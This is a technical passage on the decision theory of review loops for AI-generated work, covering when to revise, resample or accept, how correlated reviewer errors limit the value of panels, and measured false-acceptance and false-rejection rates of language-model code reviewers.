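The entry for two revisions in the middle column is calculated as follows. The first revision adds 1 to the expected loss. The reviewer then approves with probability 0.6, and accepting at a belief of 0.80 has an expected loss of 10. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.30, and a second revision followed by acceptance has an expected loss of 23.5. The total is 1 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 23.5 = 16.4.

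Stopping too early raises the expected loss by the difference between two entries in a column. An orchestrator that accepts the work immediately after the first rejection has an expected loss of 30, when three revisions would have reduced it to 13.9. One that stops after a single revision has an expected loss of 21, about 7 more than necessary.

The option of giving up later can make a revision worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Revising once and then accepting has an expected loss of 21, which is worse than the loss of 15 from giving up immediately. But the orchestrator can revise, accept if the reviewer approves, and give up if the reviewer rejects the work again. The expected loss is then 1 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 13. With the worse author, giving up immediately has the lowest expected loss, half that of accepting the rejected work.

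When the only choices are to accept or revise, a rule that looks one round ahead can accept too soon, but it never revises work that it should accept, provided its rates are right. If a single revision already has a lower expected loss than acceptance, the chance of further rounds can only add to its advantage. In the example, the rule accepts too soon at a belief of 0.80. A revision leaves that belief unchanged, so the rule accepts, with an expected loss of 10. With two revisions left, continuing has an expected loss of 9.3. The gain comes entirely from the next verdict, which helps separate good work from bad.

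The mistake raises the expected loss only slightly, from 13.9 with the full calculation to 14.3 when following the one-round rule for up to three revisions. A fixed limit of one revision raises the loss far more than looking only one round ahead does. An operator who finds dynamic programming too complicated can therefore reapply the one-round rule after every verdict.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulated coding agent with hidden variables. Controllers that tracked a belief about those variables took about 27.9 minutes per task, whether they planned one step ahead or six. A controller that treated the most likely hidden state as certain got stuck in loops and took 239 minutes. The results also support keeping the calculation in code. Tasks took 29.9 minutes when a language model supplied the probabilities and a program chose the moves, the same as with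 the true probabilities, but 32 to 33 minutes when the language model chose the moves itself. The simulated world had only 46 states and was written by a language model, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

The table of losses probably overstates the value of later rounds, because it holds the repair rate at 0.4 in every round. In the most favourable set-up that Wu and colleagues tested, the repair rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, which they explain by the easy faults being repaired first. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) followed models through up to five passes and found that the gain from each pass dropped almost to zero after the first revision. If the repair rate in the running example fell from 0.4 to 0.2 in the second round, allowing that round would reduce the expected loss by 1.8 instead of 4.6.

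### TurKontrol, a forerunner with human workers

Researchers worked on this problem well before language models could write and review. In 2010, people who wanted many small pieces of writing done cheaply usually turned to crowdsourcing websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which offer short paid jobs to anyone who wants them. One worker described a picture, another tried to improve the description, and several others voted on which version was better. A program called TurKit repeated this process until the money ran out.

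*Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (Dai, Mausam and Weld, 2010) replaced the fixed routine with a controller called TurKontrol. At each point it could pay for an improvement, pay for another vote, or submit the better of the two latest versions. It could not observe the quality of either version directly, so it kept a probability distribution, or belief, over the quality of each and updated both after every vote. A problem in which actions must be chosen from beliefs because the true state is hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

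In this model, each description has a quality between 0 and 1 instead of being either correct or defective. A description has quality q if an average diligent worker would have a probability of 1 − q of improving it. The model also assumes that voters are more likely to pick the worse of two versions when the two are close in quality, and that if one voter makes this mistake, others are more likely to make it too.

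Computing an exact solution was infeasible, so the controller looked a fixed number of steps ahead. Dai and colleagues point out that no fixed number guarantees a result close to the best, since an excellent plan can begin with steps that look poor on their own. In their simulations, looking two steps ahead always beat looking one step ahead, while three and four steps gave nearly identical results. They also compared TurKontrol with a fixed policy that used TurKontrol's average number of improvements and votes. TurKontrol achieved up to 19.7 percent more value after costs, and 25 percent more in one test with less accurate voters. When the workers were very inaccurate, the advantage almost disappeared.

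The live version needed estimates of how real workers behave. To get them, Dai, Mausam and Weld (2011), in *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, spent $4.50 on votes and $16.50 on a sample of improvements. *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account of the test that followed. TurKontrol and TurKit each produced descriptions of the same 40 pictures, with 655 workers taking part. Each improvement cost 5 cents and each vote cost 1 cent.

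For the same money, TurKontrol's picture descriptions averaged 0.67 in quality and TurKit's averaged 0.60, as rated by other workers, a statistically significant difference. To reach 0.67, TurKit needed 8.76 rounds of improvement instead of 6.25 and spent 28.7 percent more. These results are solid for a live test, but they cover only one kind of task, and picture descriptions have no answer key.

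Much of the saving seems to have come from buying votes only when they could affect a decision. TurKontrol bought none in the first two rounds, when almost any worker could improve a poor description. It bought more in later rounds, when a revision was more likely to make the description worse. TurKit bought about 2.45 votes in every round.

The test also illustrates the difference between the price of a defect and the cost ratio. The researchers set the value of a perfect description at $25, or 500 times the price of an improvement. TurKontrol still stopped after an average of 6.25 rounds, because by then another attempt was unlikely to help.

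The estimates from the sample have the same form as the belief update after a revision. On average, one worker's revision changed a description's quality from q to 0.35 + 0.34q, which improved descriptions below about 0.53 and harmed those above it. TurKontrol still reached 0.67, which was possible because it kept the earlier version and could discard a bad revision. In the four-parameter model, each revision replaces the work before it, so the break-even formula leaves out an orchestrator's option to return to a saved version.

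*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, argues for the same design. It recommends that the controlling program maintain beliefs and gather more information only when the expected value of that information exceeds its cost. The language models that do the work don't have to reason this way.

### Whether accuracy levels off or declines

Applying the belief update repeatedly shows what happens when the author revises every piece in every round, whatever the reviewer thinks of it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the result for models that revise their own answers without an outside reviewer. In the notation used here, accuracy after t rounds is

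A_t = A* − (1 − α − β)^t · (A* − A_0), where A* = α/(α + β)

The limit A* is the break-even belief. Yang and colleagues use α for the factor by which the distance to the limit shrinks in each round, which is 1 − α − β in the notation used here. In the running example, accuracy would rise from 0.70 to 0.75, then to 0.775, and eventually to 0.80. With the worse author, it would fall from 0.70 to 0.55, then to 0.475, and eventually to 0.40.

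Starting accuracy determines whether revision helps or harms, but not where accuracy ends up. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving one model sets of initial answers that were between 0 and 100 percent correct. After repeated revision, accuracy converged to the same level each time. They also took a selection of pairings from eight models and eight question sets, and used the rates from a single round to predict five rounds of revision. The predictions were close. When they prompted a model with "Are you sure?", its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell steadily towards a limit below its starting point.

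*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, shows revision raising one model's accuracy and lowering another's on the same set of school mathematics problems. The paper's rates imply a limit of 84 percent for Llama3-8B, a small model, and 88 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger one. Llama3-8B started below its limit and improved from 71.0 to 78.1 percent after one revision. GPT-4 Turbo started above its limit and fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent, even though it changed a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones than Llama3-8B did.

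The limit does not apply to a loop whose reviewer decides which pieces the author revises. In the running example, revising all 100 pieces twice takes 200 revisions and leaves 77.5 correct. Revising only the pieces that the reviewer rejects takes 49 revisions over two rounds and leaves 80.5 correct, already above the limit of 80. Yang and colleagues analyze the extreme case of a perfect reviewer, which stops the loop as soon as an answer is correct. Revision then never damages a correct answer, and accuracy approaches 100 percent as long as the repair rate stays above zero.

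If the rates are constant and α + β is no more than one, accuracy moves steadily towards its limit from one side, so it can't rise to a peak and then decline. Wu and colleagues raise this as an objection to a theory of convergence, but their own model with constant rates gives the same formula and so has the same limitation. A rise followed by a long decline requires α or β to change during the run.

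The researchers produced their peak by changing the conditions during the experiment. They set a tight length limit that cut many first drafts short. Accuracy began at 0.45 and rose to 0.87 after two revisions, as the author completed the unfinished answers. From the third round on, the researchers altered the facts in the author's copy of the problem, and accuracy fell to 0.12 by the sixth round. This shows how badly a loop can fail when its context is corrupted partway through, but it isn't evidence that ordinary loops have a peak. In the eight settings without such a change, accuracy fell from the start in six, rose in one and stayed flat in one. All eight patterns are compatible with convergence from above or below.

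The constant-rate formula correctly predicted the direction of change in both settings but overestimated the resulting accuracy. In the favourable setting, the formula used the first-round rates to predict an accuracy of about 0.94 after five revisions, but the measured accuracy was 0.875. In the stress test on the same model, it predicted that accuracy would settle near 0.29, but accuracy fell to 0.12.

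Other experiments suggest that the damage rate can also change. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that open-ended answers improved in the first few rounds, but that correct answers turned into wrong ones more often as revisions accumulated. Multiple-choice answers stayed much more stable. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) let models decide when to stop, and over repeated rounds they usually broke more answers than they fixed. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly constant rates over several rounds in the model they checked. They showed the model only its latest answer each time, which may have prevented some of the deterioration that builds up in a longer exchange.

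The acceptance threshold should therefore change from round to round if the repair and damage rates do. In the favourable setting of Wu and colleagues, the break-even belief was about 0.95 in the first round. By the fifth round, with the lower repair rate and a damage rate still near 0.02, it would have been about 0.62. An orchestrator still using the first-round threshold would keep revising work it should have accepted.

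## Theory of repeated reviews and fresh attempts

When revision breaks as much work as it fixes, the orchestrator gains nothing by sending a rejected draft back to its author. Two other options don't depend on the author's skill at revising. The orchestrator can discard the draft and request a new attempt from the task alone, or it can ask for more reviews before it decides.

### Discarding rejected work

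The four-parameter model can treat a fresh attempt as a revision that is correct with probability equal to the base rate, whatever the state of the old piece. In the running example, α is therefore 0.7 and β is 0.3. After the first rejection, a fresh attempt brings the belief back to 0.70, while a revision by the better author raises it only to 0.60. If the two cost the same, the orchestrator should choose the fresh attempt.

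That comparison assumes all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that half the tasks are easy, with a base rate of 0.95, and half are hard, with a base rate of 0.45. The average is still 0.70, but 68 percent of rejected pieces come from hard tasks. A fresh attempt at the rejected tasks is correct only 61 percent of the time, hardly better than a revision.

### Requiring several approvals

Zhao and colleagues work out what happens when the orchestrator sends each attempt to t reviews, accepts it only if all t approve, and otherwise discards it and tries again. Their theorem assumes that:

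- attempts are independent, and each is defective with the same probability ε
- the reviewer's error rates are the same for every piece, whatever its content
- the t reviews of a piece err independently once its true state is fixed
- the orchestrator pays for all t reviews and can retry without limit

An attempt is correct and passes every review with probability g = (1 − ε)(1 − p_r)^t. It is defective and passes every review with probability d = ε·p_a^t. The results follow directly:

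- error rate among accepted work: d / (g + d)
- expected attempts for each accepted piece: 1 / (g + d)
- expected reviews for each accepted piece: t / (g + d)

In the running example, ε is 0.3, p_a is 0.3 and p_r is 0.2. The last column shows the saving when the orchestrator stops reviewing a piece at its first rejection. Stopping early changes neither the error rate nor the number of attempts.

| Approvals required | Defects among accepted work | Attempts | Reviews | Reviews, stopping at first rejection |
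|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.7% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 2.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |

Each further approval multiplies the odds of a defect by p_a/(1 − p_r), here 0.375. The odds therefore fall only if the reviewer approves correct work more often than defective work, that is, if J is above zero. Requiring more approvals also raises the number of attempts, because correct work has to pass every review and only 51 percent of it passes three.

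The gain is largest when one defect ruins all the work after it. In a ten-step chain where each step has the error rates in the table, the chance of accepting at least one defect falls from 77 percent to 44 percent and then to 20 percent.

The number of approvals to require depends on how much a shipped defect costs. Suppose an attempt and a review each cost 0.5, and the orchestrator stops at the first rejection. Total cost is then lowest with one approval if a shipped defect costs 10, three if it costs 50, and five if it costs 1,000.

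A limit on attempts can cancel most of the benefit of repeated reviews if the loop releases the last piece even when it has failed its review, as in the power-grid benchmark described earlier. Zhao and colleagues give the error rate of such a loop for a single review, and the same reasoning extends to several. With a limit of three attempts, 15.8 percent of the output is defective when the rule requires one approval, 12.4 percent when it requires two, and 13.4 percent when it requires three. The strictest rule approves so little that a quarter of the tasks reach the limit, and nearly half of the pieces released at the limit are defective. An operator who wants a strict rule should hand those tasks to a person or abandon them.

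### All, a majority or any one

Unanimity is one of several ways to combine reviews. With three independent reviewers, the number of approvals is a score from 0 to 3, and a voting rule sets the cut-off for that score. In the running example, the belief is 0.05 after no approvals, 0.34 after one, 0.83 after two and 0.98 after three. The last column assumes that a rejection is final and that the reviews are free.

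| Rule for three reviewers | Correct work approved | Defective work approved | Belief after the panel approves | Best when C_FA/C_FR is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one approves | 99% | 66% | 0.78 | 0.05 and 0.51 |
| A majority approves | 90% | 22% | 0.91 | 0.51 and 4.7 |
| All approve | 51% | 2.7% | 0.98 | 4.7 and 44 |

A single reviewer's verdict could affect the decision only at cost ratios between about 0.67 and 6.2, but the panel is useful over a much wider range. At 10 to 1, following one reviewer was worse than rejecting everything. Accepting only unanimously approved work at that ratio loses 42 units per 100 submissions, compared with 70 for rejecting everything.

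A majority vote is the wrong rule for an operator who considers a defect ten times as bad as a false rejection, because it would lose 72 units, more than rejecting everything would. This is true even though a majority vote is often the default and has the highest J of the three rules, 0.68.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All of these gains rely on independent errors. A defect that fooled the reviewer once may well fool it again, because the fault is subtle or because the task description is misleading. For this case, Zhao and colleagues let the approval probability vary from piece to piece. Let U be the probability that a review approves a particular correct piece, and V the same probability for a particular defective piece. The two quantities in the theorem become

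g = (1 − ε)·E[U^t] and d = ε·E[V^t]

where E is the average over pieces. The averages of U and V are still 1 − p_r and p_a, so a single review performs exactly as before. The difference appears only when the orchestrator asks again.

Suppose a fifth of the defective work contains a fault that the reviewer never notices, and the reviewer approves the rest of the defective work 12.5 percent of the time. The overall false acceptance rate for a single review is still 0.3. If the reviewer's mistakes on correct work remain independent between reviews, the error rate among accepted work falls from 13.8 percent with one review to 12.5 percent with two, then rises to 14.4 percent with three. The third review catches almost no more defects, but it still rejects a fifth of the correct work that reaches it.

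In the extreme case, the reviewer always repeats its verdict, so U and V are either 0 or 1, and raising them to a higher power doesn't change them. The error rate stays at 13.8 percent for any number of reviews, so an operator who triples the number of reviews pays more for the same result.

Majority voting can also make approved work less reliable than a single review would. This happens exactly when voting raises the approval rate of defective work by a larger factor than that of correct work (Iyengar 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). Suppose half the defective work has a 60 percent chance of fooling each review and the other half never does, while the reviewer always gives the same verdict on correct work. A majority of three then approves 32.4 percent of defective work instead of 30 percent, and still approves 80 percent of correct work. The error rate among approved work rises from 13.8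 to 14.8 percent. With a very large panel it would approach 21 percent, because a majority would approve nearly every piece that fools most reviews.

Iyengar found that panels of language models met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

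Other measurements suggest that shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. Kohli summarised the overlap in errors as an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

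Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. On the main dataset ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent predicted for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Some of the correlation may come from the items, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. On those items, a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading.

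Using judges from different developers helps, but not much. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product labels. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and finds that shared errors persist across different model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

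A panel can still outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did, but Kohli's fell 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points short of its best judge on two further datasets. The effective number can't replace t in the theorem, because it describes how much an average of votes varies, not how often every reviewer misses a particular defect. A safer approach is for the operator to treat the whole panel and its voting rule as a single reviewer, and measure how often that reviewer approves correct and defective work. This follows from another result by Zhao and colleagues, which allows any dependence among the reviews of one piece.

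### Polling until the evidence is sufficient

A fixed panel uses as many reviews on an obvious case as on a doubtful one. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on wartime inspection in the 1940s, devised a sequential test, in which the tester decides after each observation whether to continue. In a review loop, the orchestrator would track the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdicts so far if the work is correct divided by their probability if it is defective. The ratio starts at 1. Each approval multiplies it by 2.7 and each rejection by 0.29, the same factors as in the belief update.

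The orchestrator accepts when the ratio reaches an upper boundary, rejects when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise requests another review. To accept at most a share x of defective work and reject at most a share y of correct work, it can use Wald's approximate boundaries, (1 − y)/x and y/(1 − x). With x at 5 percent and y at 10 percent, these are 18 and 0.105. Three approvals in a row give a ratio of 19, enough to accept, and two rejections in a row give 0.08, enough to reject.

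An operator who knows the costs of the errors can set the boundaries on the belief instead, using dynamic programming to compute them. For a reviewer that makes mistakes, these boundaries are closer together than the limits given earlier for an expert who is always right. The table gives the boundaries for the reviewer in the running example, assuming independent reviews, C_FR = 1 and a cost of 0.1 per review.

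| C_FA : C_FR | Reject when b is below | Accept when b is above | Starting from a belief of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Accept without a review |
| 5 : 1 | 0.48 | 0.94 | Accept after two straight approvals |
| 10 : 1 | 0.56 | 0.97 | Accept after three straight approvals |

Weighting false acceptances more heavily moves both boundaries up. At ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, an initial rejection lowers the belief to 0.40, and the orchestrator stops polling. At 5 to 1, an approval followed by a rejection leaves the belief at 0.64, so the orchestrator polls again.

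The sequential rule at 5 to 1 loses about 53 units per 100 submissions, counting both errors and reviews. Following one verdict loses 69, and always running three reviews and requiring unanimity loses 68. An orchestrator that requires two approvals and stops at the first rejection loses 55, so this much simpler rule achieves most of the reduction.

A related test does not assume independence. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who questions a model about a claim and checks its answers. A score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by the highest probability that a false claim could pass that check. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ and rejects it at the first failure. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ. If the highest probability is 0.3 for every check and δ is 5 percent, acceptance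 requires three passes.

As in the theorem for repeated reviews, each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc therefore look for numbers of checks that keep both false acceptances and false rejections within set limits. For one fairly reliable checker, any number from 2 to 11 keeps false acceptances below 10 percent and false rejections below 20 percent. For the reviewer in the running example, no number of checks keeps false acceptances below 5 percent and false rejections below 20 percent.

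Their guarantee also requires the false-pass probability to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones. A reviewer that repeats its mistakes fails this condition, but checks with fresh randomness can meet it. For example, a person can test a claimed product of two matrices by multiplying both sides of the equation by a new random list of zeros and ones each time. A wrong product passes each test with probability at most 1/2, so it passes five tests with probability at most 1/32. Few pieces of writing or code come with such a test, but when one exists, repeating it is more useful than collecting opinions.

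Polling becomes dangerous if the orchestrator stops at the first approval and ignores earlier rejections. It can do this by accident if it reruns a failed review or lets the author resubmit unchanged work to a reviewer with no memory of it. A defective piece that goes through five independent reviews at p_a = 0.3 gets at least one approval with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If four rejections come before the approval, the belief that the work is correct is 0.04, but an orchestrator that counts only the latest verdict would put it at 0.86.

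### Resampling until something passes

Stopping at the first approval is less risky when each review covers a new attempt, because a defective attempt gets only one chance to pass and a later attempt may be correct. In the running example, the probability of ending with accepted, correct work is 0.56 with one attempt allowed, 0.76 with two and 0.82 with three. It levels off at 0.86, the probability that a piece of work is correct after a single approval, because more attempts make it more likely that something passes but don't make the piece that passes more reliable.

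Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones through repeated attempts. They generated at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and at least 50 to each task in MBPP, a similar set. They used the original tests as the reviewer and much larger test suites to determine which solutions were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A defective solution converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

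Weaker models failed more often, and their passing solutions had more defects. For several of them, passing solutions were correct less often than single unreviewed attempts by GPT-4o, then a leading model, and no number of attempts could close that gap. The setting was favourable, because people had written the tests and correct solutions always passed them.

Stroebl and colleagues then counted a correct accepted solution as a gain of 1, a defective one as a loss of up to 8, and no accepted solution as 0. They subtracted nothing for each attempt. Even so, with the loss at 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they show. When the loss was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

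The best number of attempts is finite because tasks differ in difficulty, even though the tests don't become more lenient with each attempt. Easy tasks leave the loop early, so later approvals come mostly from hard ones. With the easy and hard tasks described above, 13.8 percent of the work approved at the first attempt is defective, 19 percent at the second and 24 percent at the third. When a defect loses 4 and correct work gains 1, accepting is worthwhile only if the belief that the work is correct exceeds 0.80. That belief is 0.81 for work approved at the second attempt and 0.76 at the third, so the orchestrator should allow two attempts.

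The best limit on attempts varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of defects rose slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when defects did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The models are now old, so their limits are of historical interest, but the ceiling applies to any reviewer that sometimes approves defective work.

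Later research made the argument more precise. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the shortfall from perfect accuracy, which in the simplest case is

ε × (1 − J × base rate / approval rate)

For the running example, this is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.70/0.65), or 13.8 percent, as before. If J is zero, the shortfall is 30 percent, so resampling does not help. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the more attempts it takes to get an approved answer, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. Human experts who rechecked approved answers to mathematics problems found the same pattern.

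Iyengar also shows that false acceptances reduce the probability of success by at most the number of attempts times the average false acceptance rate. If a test suite approves 1 percent of defective programs, false acceptances over five attempts reduce that probability by at most 5 percentage points. The ceiling matters most when the reviewer is lenient or the number of attempts is large.

A reviewer that gives scores can raise the maximum accuracy the loop can reach. If the orchestrator generates many candidates and submits the one with the highest score, the accuracy of the submitted work approaches that of work in the top score band. In the earlier table of cut-offs, 94 percent of the work scoring 9 or more is correct, compared with 86 percent of the work scoring 5 or more. This method helps only if the best work gets the highest scores. Iyengar also confirms that defects in stronger authors'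 work are more likely to get past the reviewer, but attributes this to a badly set cut-off when the reviewer gives scores.

Hard tasks also limit how much fresh attempts can help. In Iyengar's data, a small model solved 27 percent of competition mathematics problems on an average attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96 percent of the time. The model's actual success rates imply 61 percent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to a different author helps if the second is better at the tasks the first keeps failing. A better overall average doesn't guarantee that, and in this case the obvious alternative had trouble with many of the same problems.

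When many tasks share a budget, moving on after a failed attempt can be better than retrying the same task immediately. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares working on one task until it passes with attempting each task once and returning to the failures only after a full round. It proves that the second policy is better whenever tasks differ in difficulty and p_a + p_r is below one. With the easy and hard tasks above and a long queue, the second policy produces 0.56 correct accepted pieces per attempt, compared with 0.52 for the first. The advantage comes from leaving hard tasks until later, so it shrinks if every task must eventually be finished.

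No fixed split between attempts and reviews suits every case. Iyengar compared several common rules on mathematics, science and programming tasks, and each fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best allocation in hindsight in at least one case. A planner that first estimated the error rates and their correlations from a small labelled sample stayed within 0.8 points of the best allocation.

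## Experiments on reviewers alone: error rates and the effect of stating costs

The calculations so far have treated the reviewer's error rates as known. Experiments on fixed work, with no author to respond, can measure those rates. Experimenters can also change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the prompt or the costs it states.

### Overcorrection in code review

Jin and Chen, whose list of spurious objections appeared earlier, tested five models on their pairs of correct and faulty programs, using three prompts. The shortest asked only whether the code met the requirement, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The longest asked the model to explain any rejection and then fix the code.

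The table shows HumanEval results for the shortest prompt before each arrow and for the longest prompt after it. The last column, d′, is a second measure of discrimination.

| Reviewer | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% → 0% | 26% → 73% | 0.71 → 0.27 | 2.6 → undefined |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% → 0.6% | 26% → 36% | 0.71 → 0.63 | 2.6 → 2.9 |
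| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% → 5.5% | 26% → 34% | 0.66 → 0.60 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% → 4.9% | 36% → 49% | 0.57 → 0.46 | 1.9 → 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% → 6.1% | 57% → 84% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.8 → 0.5 |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The longest prompt made all five stricter, and J fell. J also fell for every model on the other two sets of tasks. On one of those sets, Llama approved 30 percent of the faulty programs and 22.5 percent of the correct ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

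A lower J doesn't prove that a reviewer has become worse at telling good code from bad. J also falls when a reviewer that is already very strict becomes stricter still. The measure d′, from signal detection theory, helps to separate the two explanations. It assumes that each program arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer, that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for correct and faulty programs, and that the reviewer rejects anything above a cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

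d′ = z(1 − p_a) − z(p_r)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Moving the cut-off changes both error rates but leaves d′ alone.

By this measure, the longest prompt mostly moved the threshold for Claude and Gemini. Claude's apparent gain on HumanEval comes from only three fewer false acceptances, and on the other two sets d′ changed by less than 0.1 for both models. Llama and Mistral became less discriminating on all three sets. GPT-4o is harder to classify because d′ has no finite value when a reviewer accepts no faulty programs. Its results fit a pure threshold shift, which would give a false acceptance rate of about 0.1 percent, too low to distinguish from zero in a sample this small. They also fit a moderate loss of discrimination. There is no good evidence that asking for explanations and fixes improved discrimination in any of the five models.

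Asking for an explanation alone didn't always make a model stricter. On HumanEval, it raised Mistral's false acceptance rate from 6.7 to 14.6 percent and lowered its false rejection rate from 36 to 31 percent.

Whether a stricter prompt is worth using depends on the relative costs of the two errors. On MBPP, asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut its false acceptance rate from 3.7 percent to zero but raised its false rejection rate from 35.9 to 74.1 percent. With equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, the stricter prompt is worth using only if a false acceptance costs more than about 10 times as much as a false rejection. If 70 percent of the work is correct, as in the running example, a false acceptance has to cost more than about 24 times as much.

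Running the code helped more than changing the prompt. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or broke something. Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate fell from 54.8 to 16.3 percent on HumanEval and from 69.0 to 28.9 percent on MBPP. No model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 points on any set. The improvement relies on tests that came with the benchmark, and a team with tests that good could run them before asking a model to review the code.

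Tests that a model writes are less dependable. *VerifierBench* (2026) attributes 87.9 to 96.0 percent of false rejections by such tests to tests that fail every submission for their task, good or bad. About a third of the tests in one batch of 222 did this. No revision or fresh attempt can pass such a test, so an orchestrator should suspect any test that fails several different attempts.

Not every reviewer leans towards rejection. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found that GPT-4-turbo, the best of their eight judges, approved half of the incorrect programs. One possible reason for the difference is that the faults came from different sources. Jin and Chen used known bugs, many of them planted in otherwise correct code, whereas most of the incorrect programs in the earlier study were failed attempts by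 language models. Such attempts may look more plausible, and they are what a reviewer in an agent loop has to judge.

### Prompt wording as a threshold

Similar shifts occur outside code review. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models grade 600 answers to very difficult questions. Each model saw the correct answer, which a reviewer in a loop normally doesn't have, and average accuracy was 96.5 percent. More detailed instructions rarely changed accuracy, but false acceptances fell from 81.3 percent of all errors under the basic prompt to 52.4 percent under the detailed one. That share differed by as much as 56.1 percentage points between models.

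These percentages are shares of the errors, so they can't be used as p_a. The accuracy figure is probably too high. The researchers treated a verdict as true when at least 90 percent of the judging set-ups agreed on it, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

An explicit instruction to be lenient can change a large share of a reviewer's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models labelled material as safe or unsafe, first under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. Between 32 and 70.5 percent of their verdicts reversed, and at least 99 percent of the reversals went from unsafe to safe. Even on clear cases, 30 to 68 percent of verdicts changed. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) similarly uses d′ to show that a model's standing instructions affect how readily it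 refuses requests more than how well it recognises unsafe ones.

An operator can therefore use the prompt to make a reviewer stricter or more lenient, but only crudely. "Be strict" doesn't correspond to any particular cost ratio, and the same wording affects some models more than others. The operator needs to measure both error rates again after each change of wording.

### Detecting bugs in real code changes

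The programs in these experiments are a few lines long. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on work closer to ordinary software development. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 proposed changes to 98 open-source projects and 800 more from two private codebases. Every change contained a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. The agents could explore the project and run code, but nobody told them there was a bug.

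On the open-source changes, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments 71.9 percent of the time. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7 percent of the time. Because models are improving this quickly, the error rates that Jin and Chen measured on older models are probably a poor guide to those of current models.

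The benchmark cannot be used to measure a false rejection rate, because it contains no bug-free changes. The best agent missed 28.1 percent of the bugs, but this is not a false acceptance rate, because the agent wrote comments (about six per review on average) and gave no verdict. If it missed the known bug but reported another serious problem, an orchestrator that treats any serious complaint as a rejection would still have sent the work back.

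The number of comments the orchestrator considers acts as a cut-off. Claude Opus 5 found 42 percent of the bugs with its first comment, 72 percent within five comments and 77 percent within ten. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for more comprehensive reviews had a similar effect. It found about 5 percentage points more of the bugs within five comments, while the number of comments per review rose by nearly half. Because the test included no bug-free changes, there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from better reviewing and how much from a lower threshold for commenting.

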